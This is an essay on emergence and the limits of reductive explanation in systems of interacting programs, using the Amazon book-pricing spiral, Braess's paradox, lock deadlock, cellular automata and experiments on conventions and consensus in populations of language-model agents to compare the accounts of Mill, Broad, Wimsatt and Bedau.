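# Emergence and the limits of reductive explanation in systems of interacting algorithms

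## What it means to explain a system by its components

Philosophers and scientists call a property of a whole emergent when it depends on the parts yet is in some respect autonomous. The parts may lack the property, there may be no short way to derive it from them, or, on the boldest view, it may have effects that the parts alone could not produce. Reductive explanation is the attempt to account for such a property by the parts, their arrangement and their interactions. The debate developed around chemistry, life and the mind, but it also applies to software systems in which many programs interact, such as pricing programs, trading systems, cellular automata (grids of cells that each update by a fixed rule from the states of their neighbours) and populations of language-model agents (large language models that each run in a loop to read messages or data, decide and act). In such systems,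 a component is one program, learning system or agent, which takes inputs, keeps a state and produces outputs. A macro property, such as a consensus, a deadlock or a price that climbs without limit, belongs to the system as a whole.

Software is a good test case because an engineer can often inspect a component's complete code and may still fail to predict what two components will do together.

### Two pricing rules and a biology book

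In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 text in developmental biology by Peter Lawrence, at well over a million dollars each. Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley whose postdoc had gone looking for a copy, followed the listings day by day. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out the two sellers' pricing rules from the prices alone. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Write p for profnath's price, b for bordeebook's, and number the daily rounds n:

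p(n+1) = 0.9983 × b(n)

b(n+1) = 1.270589 × p(n+1)

Putting the upper line into the lower gives b(n+1) = 1.268429 × b(n), and therefore

b(n) = b(0) × 1.268429ⁿ

The price grows by about 27 percent a round and doubles roughly every three days. When Eisen's lab first looked, profnath was asking 1,730,045.91 dollars, which puts bordeebook's price at about 2.2 million. Ten rounds multiply that by 10.78, to about 23.7 million. Eisen recorded a peak of 23,698,655.93 dollars on 18 April. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), drawing on CNN, gives 8 April, ten days earlier, as the day he began watching. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars and bordeebook's followed to 134.97, the same ratio as before. If the two rules had kept running, the price would have taken about 51 rounds to climb back to its peak.

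Each rule makes commercial sense. The seller profnath undercut its rival by a hair. Eisen's guess about bordeebook is that it did not own the book at all: it relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer, and its price had to cover the cost of buying a copy elsewhere. (It is a guess. Eisen saw prices, not code or stockrooms.)

Neither rule alone makes the price grow. Against a seller whose price is fixed at 100 dollars, profnath's undercutting rule sets a price of 99.83 dollars and bordeebook's mark-up rule sets one of 127.06 dollars, and neither price changes after that. Two copies of the undercutting rule responding to each other lower the price by about a third of a percent per round, while two copies of the mark-up rule multiply it by 1.61 per round. Whether the price climbs or sinks depends on whether the product of the two sellers' factors exceeds 1, and neither program stores or computes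 that product.

### What a "complete description" of the components includes

Whether a complete description of each program explains the spiral depends on what the description includes.

An isolated description gives each program's code or its input-output function, which maps every price the program might read to the price it would post. It does not specify whose price the program reads. If both programs had tracked a third seller whose price stayed at 100 dollars, the same code would have posted prices of 99.83 and 127.06 dollars indefinitely. The spiral does not follow from the isolated description, because that description is equally true of a market without a spiral.

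A wired description adds which components interact. Once we know that each of the two programs reads the other's price, we can multiply their pricing factors to get 1.268 and conclude that prices will rise from any positive starting point as long as both programs keep updating. This is enough to derive the general pattern of the spiral, but not the dollar amounts or dates.

A full description also includes the initial state, the outside inputs and the timing of each update. Together with the rules, these determine the price on any given day of the climb. The outside inputs are needed to explain the collapse on 19 April, which follows from neither rule. Eisen supposes that somebody finally noticed, and a person changing the price is an outside input.

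The spiral can be derived from the full description, but not from the isolated one. People often say of software that nothing in the individual agents explains what the group did. If they mean isolated descriptions, this is nearly always true, since hardly any effect of interaction follows from those. The claim becomes interesting when it is about the full description. Mark Bedau, a philosopher at Reed College, adopts that standard. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he takes the "micro facts" of a system to be the rule by which its smallest elements change, the states and locations of all of them at a given time, whatever enters or leaves an open system, and the chance events in a nondeterministic system.

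Learned components are harder to know completely than simple rules. Anyone can see the whole input-output function of a one-line pricing rule at a glance. A language-model agent's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) also describe it in isolation, and the engineer can run it on any input, but knows its outputs only for the inputs that somebody has tried. Bedau similarly argues that knowing how a context-sensitive part behaves alone, or in a few simple settings, does not tell an observer how it will behave in all settings. So when a group of agents does something that no test of a single agent foreshadowed, one possible explanation is that the group produced inputs the testers never tried. In that case, the testers' knowledge of the component was incomplete.

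### Supervenience and three kinds of reduction

The full description determines whether there is a price spiral, and philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines a set of properties A as supervening on a set B just in case no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. In the entry's example, a perfect forger copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, because that arrangement supervenes on the microphysical details of the canvas. Its price and author can differ, because they depend on facts outside the canvas. Similarly, the price spiral supervenes on the two programs' code together with the connections, starting prices, inputs and timing, but not on the code alone,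 since the same code can run in a calm market.

The converse need not hold. Factors of 1.1 and 1.2 would also produce a spiral, so markets can share the macro property while their components differ. Supervenience also varies in strength, depending on whether the "cannot" in the definition is a matter of logic or only a consequence of the laws of nature. Even the strongest form is only a pattern of covariation, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science records an early and persistent worry that such a pattern may merely indicate that one thing determines another, without being the determination itself. According to the Stanford entry, everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience. Whether supervenience is enough for reduction depends on what one takes reduction to be.

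Reduction can mean at least three things. Reduction of what exists is the claim that the whole consists only of its components in a certain arrangement. Reduction of causes is the claim that whatever the whole brings about, the components bring about by acting on one another. Explanatory reduction means explaining a property of the whole from the components, their arrangement and their interactions. The Amazon price spiral reduces in all three senses. The page contained only two sellers' listings, each price change resulted from an update by one program, and a line of arithmetic explains the trend.

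Success in one kind of reduction does not guarantee success in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) classifies the kinds a little differently, treating the methodological advice to study living things at the lowest possible level as a separate kind, and also finds no straightforward entailment between them. The current dispute in biology is about explanation. According to *Reductionism in a historical science*, both sides accept that the physical and chemical facts determine all the biological ones, but they disagree about whether molecular biology can or must explain, complete or replace the explanations that biologists give at higher levels.

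Writing about AI often assumes that if a system's components determine its behaviour, they also explain it. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, sets out to demystify talk of neural networks acquiring minds of their own. Kim argues that a trained network's capacity to predict is "exhaustively determined by" its numerical values and the rules that govern them, and takes this to fit the view that the capacity is reductively explainable. Moving from this premise about what exists and what causes what to a conclusion about explanation requires a further argument, because Bedau grants the same premise for a whole class of systems and still holds that their behaviour resists explanatory reduction. Kim may well be right that no new powers are at work in a network, but that leaves open whether anyone can explain what it does.

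### Dependence, autonomy and three notions of emergence

According to Bedau, all notions of emergence share two hallmarks. Emergent phenomena depend on underlying processes, and they are autonomous from those processes. Bedau deliberately leaves both hallmarks vague, so that any way of meeting the two together counts as a candidate notion. The hallmarks seem to conflict, so a good definition has to say in what respect the macro property is dependent and in what respect it is autonomous.

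Bedau distinguishes three kinds of emergent property. A property is nominally emergent if it belongs to the whole and is of a kind that no single component can have. It is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the micro facts, but only by simulating the system step by step. It is strongly emergent if it has causal powers that do not follow, even in principle, from the micro facts and micro laws.

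Nominal emergence is the least demanding of these, and every macro property in the other two families is also nominally emergent. A cup of water is fluid and transparent, and a single water molecule cannot be either. Dependence here means only that wholes depend on their constituents, and autonomy means only that the property does not apply to the constituents individually. This is not mysterious, but the notion is too broad. Bedau's own counterexample is a circle. No point on it has a shape, so circularity is nominally emergent, yet anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can immediately infer the circle. The older literature calls such properties resultant. Mutual escalation between two sellers is also resultant, because one seller cannot have it alone and it follows from the wired description in a single line. The notion also gives no criterion for which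 properties apply only to wholes, so we must already be able to identify them.

### From Mill to Anderson

The contrast between resultant and emergent properties goes back to John Stuart Mill's *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). In mechanics, Mill observed, two forces pushing a body north and east together leave it where they would have left it by acting one after the other, so the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. This doesn't hold in chemistry, where water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Mill called the new laws that apply in such cases heteropathic. G. H. Lewes first used the word "emergence" for a position of this kind in 1875, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. Broad (1925) gave the position its most exact form in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. Broad argued that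 explaining a whole always requires two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which their separate behaviours combine. This is true even of two taps filling a tank. If they draw on one pipe, each delivers less when both run. If one runs hot and the other cold, mixing changes the volume although each tap does what it did alone. A person who has never seen a clock can predict its behaviour from its plan, because the law of combination is familiar from other machines. But Broad thought that nobody could predict the properties of silver chloride by studying silver, chlorine and their other compounds. A property of a whole is emergent in Broad's sense if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other kinds of whole.

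Broad was wise to add "so far as we know", since quantum chemistry soon began to weaken the boundary that the chemical examples relied on. Interest revived in the 1970s with the study of complex non-linear systems. By then the physicist Philip Anderson had argued for autonomy without relying on a gap in the laws. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts reductionism but denies a "constructionist" hypothesis that people tend to read into it, that whoever has the fundamental laws can rebuild the world from them. Anderson notes that physicists took thirty years to explain superconductivity after they had every fundamental law they needed. By itself, this delay shows only how hard the derivation was. Anderson also argues that some behaviour, such as the rotation of a nucleus with a definite shape, can be rigorously defined only for a system of infinitely many bodies. A physicist who began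 with the laws and a computer would therefore have to solve an infinite problem and then apply the answer to a finite nucleus.

These accounts apply unevenly to interacting programs. Mill's condition has two parts, and the pricing rules meet only one. Each rule operates alongside the other exactly as it did alone, but their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, since a single adjustment from each seller, taken separately, does not add up to exponential growth. By Broad's standard, the pair resembles the clock. The law of combination is that one program's output serves as the other's input, and an engineer who has learned this from other software can apply it to two programs that have never been run together. As long as the programs themselves stay fixed, this removes the obstacle that Broad saw in silver chloride. Anderson's doubt carries over to programs much better, because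 it concerns whether anyone can actually get from the rules to the behaviour of a large system, and what concepts they would need to do so.

### "Emergent abilities" of language models

In AI research, "emergent" has another, largely unrelated meaning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of large language models emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' performance. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) repeat a standard example in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. On a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

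A follow-up study by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in 2023 found that for some of these abilities the jump disappears under a more continuous measure of success. Suppose, for example, that a test accepts a three-digit answer only if every digit is right, and that a model gets each digit right independently of the others. For three models of increasing size, digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 percent then give test scores of about 1, 8 and 80 percent, although the digit accuracies do not jump suddenly at the largest size. Other researchers have questioned how far the finding generalises.

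Its outcome hardly matters to the question of wholes and parts, because a curve of this sort compares one model with another. It does not identify components within a system or show how their interactions produce a property of the whole. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a program which works only once its last control loop is in place will also show a sudden jump in performance, and nobody would call that emergence. Emergence in physics does not require abruptness either. Fluid dynamics describes a liquid by a few bulk quantities and ignores the individual molecules, whether or not anything changes suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues ask instead for evidence that the network has reorganised internally in a way that permits a shorter description of its workings, one that still predicts what the network will do. This is again a question about parts and wholes, but the parts are artificial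 neurons rather than the two booksellers.

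## Emergence as dependence on organisation

Nominal emergence requires the whole to have a new kind of property, but it is hard to say when two properties are of the same kind. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler gives the example of a person who weighs 70 kilograms. Every part of that person weighs something, but no part weighs 70 kilograms, so whether the weight is new to the whole depends on how finely we sort properties. In *Aggregativity*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (1997) asks instead whether the property depends on how the parts are organised. Weight does not, because the parts would have the same total weight in any arrangement. Wimsatt calls such properties aggregative and counts every other property of a whole as emergent.

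### The four conditions

There are endless ways for parts to be organised, so Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, works backwards and defines the case in which organisation makes no difference. Suppose somebody has divided a system into parts, and a composition function gives the system's property P from the properties of those parts. P is aggregative under that division if it meets four conditions:

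1. Intersubstitution: P stays the same when we rearrange the parts, or exchange any number of them for equally many parts from a relevant equivalence class.
2. Size scaling: P stays qualitatively similar when we add or remove parts. It is either identical or, if it is a quantity, different only in value.
3. Decomposition and reaggregation: P stays the same when we take the system apart and regroup the parts.
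4. Linearity: the parts have no cooperative or inhibitory interactions that affect P.

Wimsatt illustrates the conditions for aggregativity with idealised amplifiers connected in a row. If four amplifiers multiply a signal by 2, 3, 5 and 10, the row multiplies it by 300 in any order. Adding a fifth amplifier changes the total gain but not how we calculate it, and treating the first two as a single amplifier with a factor of 6 leaves the total the same. Although the factors multiply, Wimsatt counts the case as linear because the gains add when measured in decibels.

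The amplifiers pass only because we held some things fixed. If we wire some of them side by side instead of in a row, it matters which amplifier goes where. Real amplifiers also distort signals that are too weak or too strong, so their order matters even in a row.

Each kind of failure points to a different feature of the organisation. When intersubstitution fails, the positions in the system are not equivalent. When size scaling fails, there is often a threshold, as when one more lump of fissile material starts a chain reaction. If regrouping changes the property, the boundaries between subsystems matter. If linearity fails, what one part contributes depends on the others. For example, the four subunits of a haemoglobin molecule take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately. The conditions overlap, and Wimsatt concedes they may not be fully independent.

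### Disks, roads and locks

Total storage meets all four conditions. Disks of 1, 1, 3 and 3 terabytes hold 8 terabytes however they are arranged in racks, adding a 2-terabyte disk brings the total to 10, and summing by rack gives the same total as summing by disk. No disk changes the capacity of another.

Usable storage can fail the condition of intersubstitution. Suppose the operator has two 1-terabyte disks and two 3-terabyte disks and mirrors them in pairs, so that both disks in a pair keep the same data and the pair holds only as much as its smaller disk. Pairing disks of the same size gives 1 + 3 = 4 usable terabytes, while pairing each small disk with a large one gives 1 + 1 = 2. Swapping disks between pairs therefore changes the usable storage, even though the disks are the same.

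Travel time fails more dramatically when every user picks the route that is fastest for that user alone. The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road in such a network can make everybody's journey longer. Let 4,000 users travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes x/100 minutes when x users are on it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The users divide equally, and each journey takes

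2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now an engineer opens a link from A to B that takes no time at all. Even with all 4,000 users on it, the narrow road out of Start takes 40 minutes, so it beats the 45-minute road to B. By the same reasoning, everyone at A crosses to B and takes the narrow road to End. Each journey now takes

4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes.

Nobody gains by going back to an old route, which would now take 85 minutes. A central planner could still make good use of the link by sending 500 users across it and 1,750 along each of the old routes, for an average of about 64.7 minutes. The extra 15 minutes come from the combination of this layout and selfish choice.

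The network fails intersubstitution because rearranging its roads changes the journey time. With the link, the original arrangement of the five roads gives 80 minutes. If we swap the wide road from Start to B and the narrow road from B to End, every route has one narrow road and one wide one, and the journey takes 65 minutes with or without the link. Size scaling holds only in the loose sense that travel time is still a number of minutes. The link shortens the journey with fewer than 3,000 users and lengthens it with between 3,000 and 9,000, so we cannot calculate the new time from the old time and the length of the link. Reaggregation fails because analysing the two original routes separately and combining the results gives 65 minutes and misses the traffic that crosses between them. Linearity fails because each user on a narrow road delays all the others there.

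Deadlock is a property of the same sort, and it can arise with only two programs. A lock is a marker that only one program at a time can hold, and programmers use locks to stop two programs from changing the same record at once. Suppose one program transfers money from account A to account B, locking A and then B, while another transfers money from B to A, locking B and then A. Both programs are correct, and each, when run alone, takes its two locks, moves the money and releases the locks. But if the first program locks A and the second locks B before either has its other lock, neither ever finishes, because each is waiting for a lock that the other will release only when it has finished.

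If we rewrite the second program to make the same transfer but lock A first, the two programs can no longer deadlock, although the old and new versions behave identically when run alone. A single program cannot deadlock in this way, so the property appears when we add a second part. It disappears if we regroup the two into a single program that completes one transfer before starting the other. The interaction is inhibitory because each program blocks the other.

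Testing either program alone will not reveal the fault, and testing both together may miss it because it depends on timing. But an engineer can find it without running the programs, by drawing an arrow from one lock to another whenever a program requests the second while holding the first. If the arrows form no loop, these locks cannot produce a deadlock. Engineers usually prevent loops by numbering the locks and making every program take them in ascending order.

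### A population that settles on a name

Populations of language-model agents are a harder test, because nobody has a complete table of what each agent does. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied them with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. At each step the experimenters pick two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of single letters. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains its last five encounters, the resulting score and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a wider population, and agents gain points only by matching their current partner.

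The main runs used 24 agents and ten names, and every agent in a population ran on the same model. Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. At first several names were about equally common, and then one rapidly took over. Populations built on Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer to reach a shared name, but all the others did so by about the fifteenth round. The agents also reached agreement when there were 200 of them and when the list had 26 names.

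Some names won much more often than others, whereas interchangeable names should win equally often. The order of the list cannot explain this, because the experimenters shuffled it for every agent at every encounter. The agents' own preferences explain it in some cases. Given the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the populations. But on a ten-letter list without A, populations of Llama 2 and Claude agents still favoured particular letters, even though the agents showed no significant preference when their memories were empty.

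To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two names, Q and M. None of the four models significantly preferred either name on the first move, yet the populations of every model favoured one. For Llama 3.1, the experimenters measured how a single agent responds to the most likely early histories. The agent chose M 50.8 percent of the time on its first move and 48.7 percent on its second, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. On the third move, it chose M 56.3 percent of the time across the eight most likely histories, which is significantly different from an even split.

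The measurements also show where the tilt comes from. Those eight histories form four mirror-image pairs, in which exchanging Q and M turns one history into the other. An agent that treated the names alike would choose M after one history as often as it chose Q after its mirror image. But after playing M against Q and then Q against M, failing both times, the agent chose M 84.8 percent of the time, while after the mirrored history it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. This pair accounts for nearly four-fifths of the third-move tilt. Later encounters amplify the tilt because agents almost always repeat a name that has just succeeded, and they meet M in successful encounters more and more often.

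So it is a little misleading to say that unbiased agents produced a biased population. The agents were unbiased when their memories were empty, but an empty memory is only one of many possible inputs. Their response to two failures was biased from the start, and such failures occurred during the game. The collective bias depends on organisation because it requires repeated encounters in which each agent's choice becomes part of another's memory. It can also be explained in terms of the individual agents, provided the description of each agent includes its responses to those memories.

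Barrie and Törnberg argue that emergent behaviour in language models looks the same as data leakage, in which a model reproduces experiments from its training data. Leakage could help explain why the agents coordinate at all, since the naming game has a long published history, but it seems a poor explanation of why M beats Q.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established convention. They started with populations in which every agent remembered only the established name, and added committed agents that always used the other. Everyone switched if the number of committed agents exceeded a threshold; otherwise the population stayed mixed. Earlier experiments with people had put this threshold at about 25 percent, but here it ranged from 2 percent, about one agent in a population of 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which name was established. The name that tended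 to win when there was no existing convention was also harder to replace. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents.

This is a clear failure of size scaling, because one more committed agent can determine whether the whole population changes its convention. The exact percentages should not be applied to other systems, because the agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, were paired at random rather than through a network, and chose between arbitrary letters.

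### Influence in pairs and in groups

The naming game suggests testing agents with the inputs that a group will give them. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found that a shortcut, measuring how much one agent influences another and inferring the group's behaviour from that, can give the opposite of the correct answer.

Yang showed an agent a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied that opinion, and recorded how far the agent's own opinion moved. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's opinion against its neighbour's. An agent with a gain of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a gain of 1 adopts the neighbour's opinion. DeepSeek had the highest gain of the five models, at 0.43, followed by Qwen at 0.28, Gemini at 0.25, GPT-5.5 at 0.18 and Claude at 0.15. One would therefore expect a group of DeepSeek agents to reach agreement most easily and a group of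 Claude agents least easily.

Yang then ran discussions among six agents who exchanged written arguments. The final spread of opinions averaged 3.0 points in the Claude group and 4.6 in the GPT-5.5 group, but stayed between 59 and 76 points in the other three. A different measurement correctly separated the models that converged from those that did not. Yang placed a single agent before a group that argued in writing for a distant opinion, and the group's pull on the agent was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the rest. The same split appeared with ten agents and on sparser networks. Across sixteen models, those with a stronger group pull tended to have a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70). Mixtral-8x22B was an exception, as it moved toward the group's opinion in the test but did not converge in discussion.

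This bears on the linearity condition. In the classical models of opinion change, an agent adds up or averages its neighbours' influences. Yang proves that under any additive rule, an agent that moves towards one neighbour must also move towards a group that holds the same opinion. DeepSeek moved towards one neighbour but hardly at all towards the group.

However, the two measurements differed in the form of the message as well as the number of neighbours, because the single neighbour gave a number and the group gave arguments. When a single neighbour also argued in writing, GPT-5.5's gain rose to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell to 0.27, which puts those two in the same order as their group results. Part of the reversal therefore comes from the form of the message. When everyone gave numbers, a group of five moved Claude and GPT-5.5 about three times as far as one neighbour did, which is consistent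 with an additive rule. Across fifteen models, the negative link between pairwise and group influence is only suggestive (p = 0.07). The practical conclusion, that agents should be measured under the conditions they will meet in a group to predict how the group behaves, is firmer than the theoretical one.

Yang also tests whether a consensus depends on interaction by starting the same group from different average opinions and seeing where it ends. On debatable questions such as remote work, the groups ended near the average they began with. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended near zero wherever they started. A single agent also places the claim near zero, so the members of these groups would have agreed without talking.

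### Breadth and the choice of parts

Hardly any property passes all four tests. In Wimsatt's table of examples, only mass passes without qualification, and he finds little that is truly aggregative beyond conserved quantities such as momentum and net charge. Even volume fails, since salt and water take up less space mixed than apart. Bedau's circle counts as emergent again, because moving the points destroys it. If nearly every interesting property is emergent, calling a property emergent conveys very little.

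Wimsatt accepts that critics might fairly call this "a very weak notion of emergence", but replies that most scientists he knows use the word this way, since they want to keep both emergence and reductionism. That defends the usage, but the label is less informative than knowing which conditions fail, and by how much. Deadlock and the naming game are both emergent on this account, but an engineer who knows that deadlock fails intersubstitution can look at the order of the locks, and one who knows that a naming-game convention fails size scaling can look for a threshold.

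Critics can also object that the verdict depends on how we divide the system, and that a real property of the world should not depend on this choice. In the mirrored disks example, usable storage fails intersubstitution if the parts are disks, but if the parts are mirrored pairs, it is a simple sum and passes every test. Wimsatt's main example comes from genetics. To a first approximation, we can calculate how common a type of sperm or egg is by multiplying the frequencies of the chromosomes in it. The same calculation with genes goes wrong because genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together.

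Wimsatt turns this into a method. A property can meet the conditions approximately, within a chosen tolerance, so we can compare ways of dividing a system and look for the one under which the property is closest to a sum over the parts. Those parts are good candidates for real units, as the pair is for storage and the chromosome is for inheritance. A closely related idea is near-decomposability, which holds that a system consists of modules that interact only weakly. I find Wimsatt's method a good answer for anyone trying to understand a system, though it gives up on a single list of emergent properties that holds under every division.

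The method's characteristic danger is that people find a convenient division and forget the conditions that made it work. This is easy to do with two formulas that the biologist Richard Levins gave for the fitness of an organism that meets several environments. If the organism has fitness 0.9 in one environment and 0.4 in another, and meets them equally often, a weighted sum gives 0.65 and a weighted product gives 0.6. Neither formula includes the order of the environments, so fitness looks aggregative in both. But Levins meant the sum for patches so small that the organism experiences their average, and the product for patches so large that it has to survive each in turn. Rearranging small patches into large ones turns the first case into the second, so order does matter. Wimsatt concludes that we have to check the assumptions behind an equation as well as its form.

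### Emergence with a complete explanation

All of this is compatible with explanatory reduction. Wimsatt's standard example is an electronic oscillator, which an engineer makes by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. No component oscillates alone, but an engineer can calculate the frequency and amplitude from the components and the circuit. The 80-minute journey, the deadlock and the Amazon price spiral also depend on organisation, and we explain them by describing that organisation and working out its effects. Kistler likewise holds that emergence and reduction are compatible, but he also requires an emergent property to give the whole causal powers that the parts lack.

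Wimsatt also expects scientists to find more emergent properties as science advances. Early in a research programme, people who do not yet know how the parts of a system interact tend to treat them as interchangeable or independent, which he thinks explains the exaggerated early claims for the human genome project. Later models add the interactions, and more properties turn out to depend on how the parts are arranged. The opposite expectation, that emergence will shrink, goes back to Broad, for whom deducing a property would show that it had never been emergent.

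## Weak emergence: derivable only by simulation

Unlike Broad, Mark Bedau applies the term "emergent" to properties that can be deduced from the parts, provided the deduction has to take a certain form. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau 1997) defines a macro state as weakly emergent if an observer can derive it from the rule governing the parts and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". In Bedau's fuller 2002 definition, a nominally emergent property of a locally reducible system is weakly emergent if and only if it is derivable from all the system's micro facts, and only by simulation.

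### The clauses of the definition

In a locally reducible system, every large object consists only of small parts, and every macro property depends only on the states and arrangement of those parts. Fixed rules determine each part's next state from its present state and the states of its neighbours. Such a system excludes strong emergence, because its large objects have only the causal powers that their parts give them.

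The micro facts are everything in a full description of the system. They include any chance events, so we can speak of deriving an outcome even when the rules are partly random.

To derive a property by simulation, we apply the rules to every part, combine the results, and repeat. This always works in a locally reducible system, so a property is weakly emergent only if there is no other way to derive it. A short-cut derivation reaches a future macro state without passing through every micro event, usually with a formula that works for any time. A property with a short-cut derivation is resultant, not weakly emergent. Bedau borrows a rough test from James Crutchfield and colleagues, who studied chaotic systems. When simulation is needed, the work grows in proportion to how far ahead we want to look.

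Whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. Bedau points out that if a new Newton discovered a formula for some class of systems, we would change our minds about which of their properties are weakly emergent, but the properties themselves would not have changed.

Greater computing speed shortens each step of a simulation but does not reduce the number of steps. Bedau imagines a calculator that never errs and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Its answers might look instantaneous to us, but if there is no valid short-cut from the micro facts to the answer, it still has to work out each state from the one before.

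Stephen Wolfram, who studied cellular automata systematically, calls a system computationally irreducible if no computation essentially simpler than the system's own workings can determine what it will do. Bedau equates this with weak emergence. On this view, a natural system computes its own future as its parts interact, and the lack of an essentially simpler method would explain why people who study complex systems rely so heavily on simulations. The word "essentially" leaves open how much simpler a method would have to be to count.

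### Five rules for a grid of cells

Bedau's five examples are cellular automata on an infinite square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, and all cells update at the same time. The automata differ only in their update rule.

| System | A dead cell comes alive if | A living cell stays alive if | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | always | always | Every cell is alive after one step |
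| Spreading Life | at least one neighbour is alive | always | Life spreads in all directions |
| Game of Life | exactly three neighbours are alive | two or three neighbours are alive | None |
| 3-3 Life | exactly three neighbours are alive | exactly three neighbours are alive | Collapse to a few small patterns |
| 2-2 Life | exactly two neighbours are alive | exactly two neighbours are alive | Disorder spreads without end |

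Some patterns in John Conway's Game of Life are easy to work out. In a two-by-two block, each living cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no dead cell beside the block has more than two, so the block never changes. A row of three living cells flips between horizontal and vertical for ever. Bedau calls such repeating patterns blinkers. A glider is a pattern of five living cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

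The R pentomino also has five living cells: one in the centre, one above it, one below, one to the left and one to the upper right. At the first step the centre cell dies because it has four living neighbours, and two dead cells with three living neighbours come alive, leaving six living cells. The pattern then grows irregularly, producing debris and gliders. People ran it to find out whether it would grow for ever. After 1,103 steps it settled into unchanging patterns and blinkers in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Six gliders had escaped by then, but a glider always has five living cells, so the number of living cells stopped growing.

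A simulation alone, however long, cannot show that growth will never resume. The simulation gives the state at step 1,103, and a short argument about blocks, blinkers and departing gliders shows that growth will not resume after that. "Only by simulation" must therefore mean that every derivation includes a simulation, though it may include other reasoning too.

In Spreading Life, by contrast, a single living cell grows into a square with sides of 2n + 1 cells after n steps, so there are (2n + 1)² living cells. We can calculate that 4,870,849 cells are alive after 1,103 steps without computing the steps in between. Neither Spreading Life nor All Life has any weakly emergent properties.

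The other two systems are predictable in general but not in detail. Bedau started them from the same random pattern. By step 14, 3-3 Life had collapsed to six blinkers and one unchanging pattern, while 2-2 Life produced a disordered "slime" that kept spreading. Moving one living cell at the start of 2-2 Life changes the details of the slime but not its general character. Bedau still counts both systems as weakly emergent. We learn their general laws by watching many runs, and we can find out exactly which blinkers or slime a given start will produce only by simulating it.

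### Prices, roads and locks

By this standard the Amazon price spiral is not weakly emergent, because calculating bordeebook's price with the formula takes no more work for the thousandth round than for the tenth. Real prices come in whole cents, so each program also has to round, and the rounding errors grow with the price. Calculating the exact price may therefore require a simulation, but if the price starts at 100 dollars, the formula is never off by more than about a twentieth of one percent. The rate at which the price climbs is thus a resultant property of the market, while the exact price may be a weakly emergent one.

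A line of arithmetic also gives the 80-minute journey time, and a diagram of lock requests shows whether two programs can deadlock. Wimsatt counts both results as emergent because they depend on organisation, but Bedau's notion excludes them because they can be derived without simulation.

### Gliders with and without a gun

Bedau thinks that some weakly emergent patterns reveal more about the world than others. A disorderly heap of cells in the Game of Life might happen to send out six evenly spaced gliders along one line. The only explanation would be the combined history of the cells involved. The same stream could instead come from a glider gun, a pattern that returns to its starting state at regular intervals, every 46 steps in Bedau's example, and releases a glider each time.

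Here too the histories of the cells account for the stream, but Bedau argues that they leave out an explanation that holds only at the macro level, because it would remain true if those histories had been different. If something had destroyed the first six gliders, the gun would have fired six more like them, and guns made from different arrangements of cells would have produced a similar stream. Bedau compares this to a transit strike that puts so many cars on the road that everybody in an office is late. We could trace how each car came to block the next, but other cars would have caused the same jam, because the traffic had passed a critical density.

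Bedau says that in the accidental case, the macro description is autonomous only in the sense that we cannot follow all the details. In the robust case, the regularity holds across indefinitely many micro arrangements, which he takes to reveal an objective structure. He also holds that the gun causes changes in individual cells, which raises the separate problem of downward causation.

The argument is circular unless we define a gun without mentioning the gliders it emits. We can define a gun by its return to the same state, but then we need to simulate only one period of 46 steps to know that each further period adds five living cells, as long as nothing blocks the gliders. The regularity that makes the macro explanation a good one also makes the later behaviour easy to derive. We may still need a simulation to discover that a particular pattern of cells is a gun or will become one.

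### Proving that there is no short-cut

Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the fate of the R pentomino is derivable only by simulation, and that there may not be one. He argues that a claim of weak emergence can still have substantial empirical support. But that support must rest largely on people's failure to find a short-cut, and they could easily have missed one.

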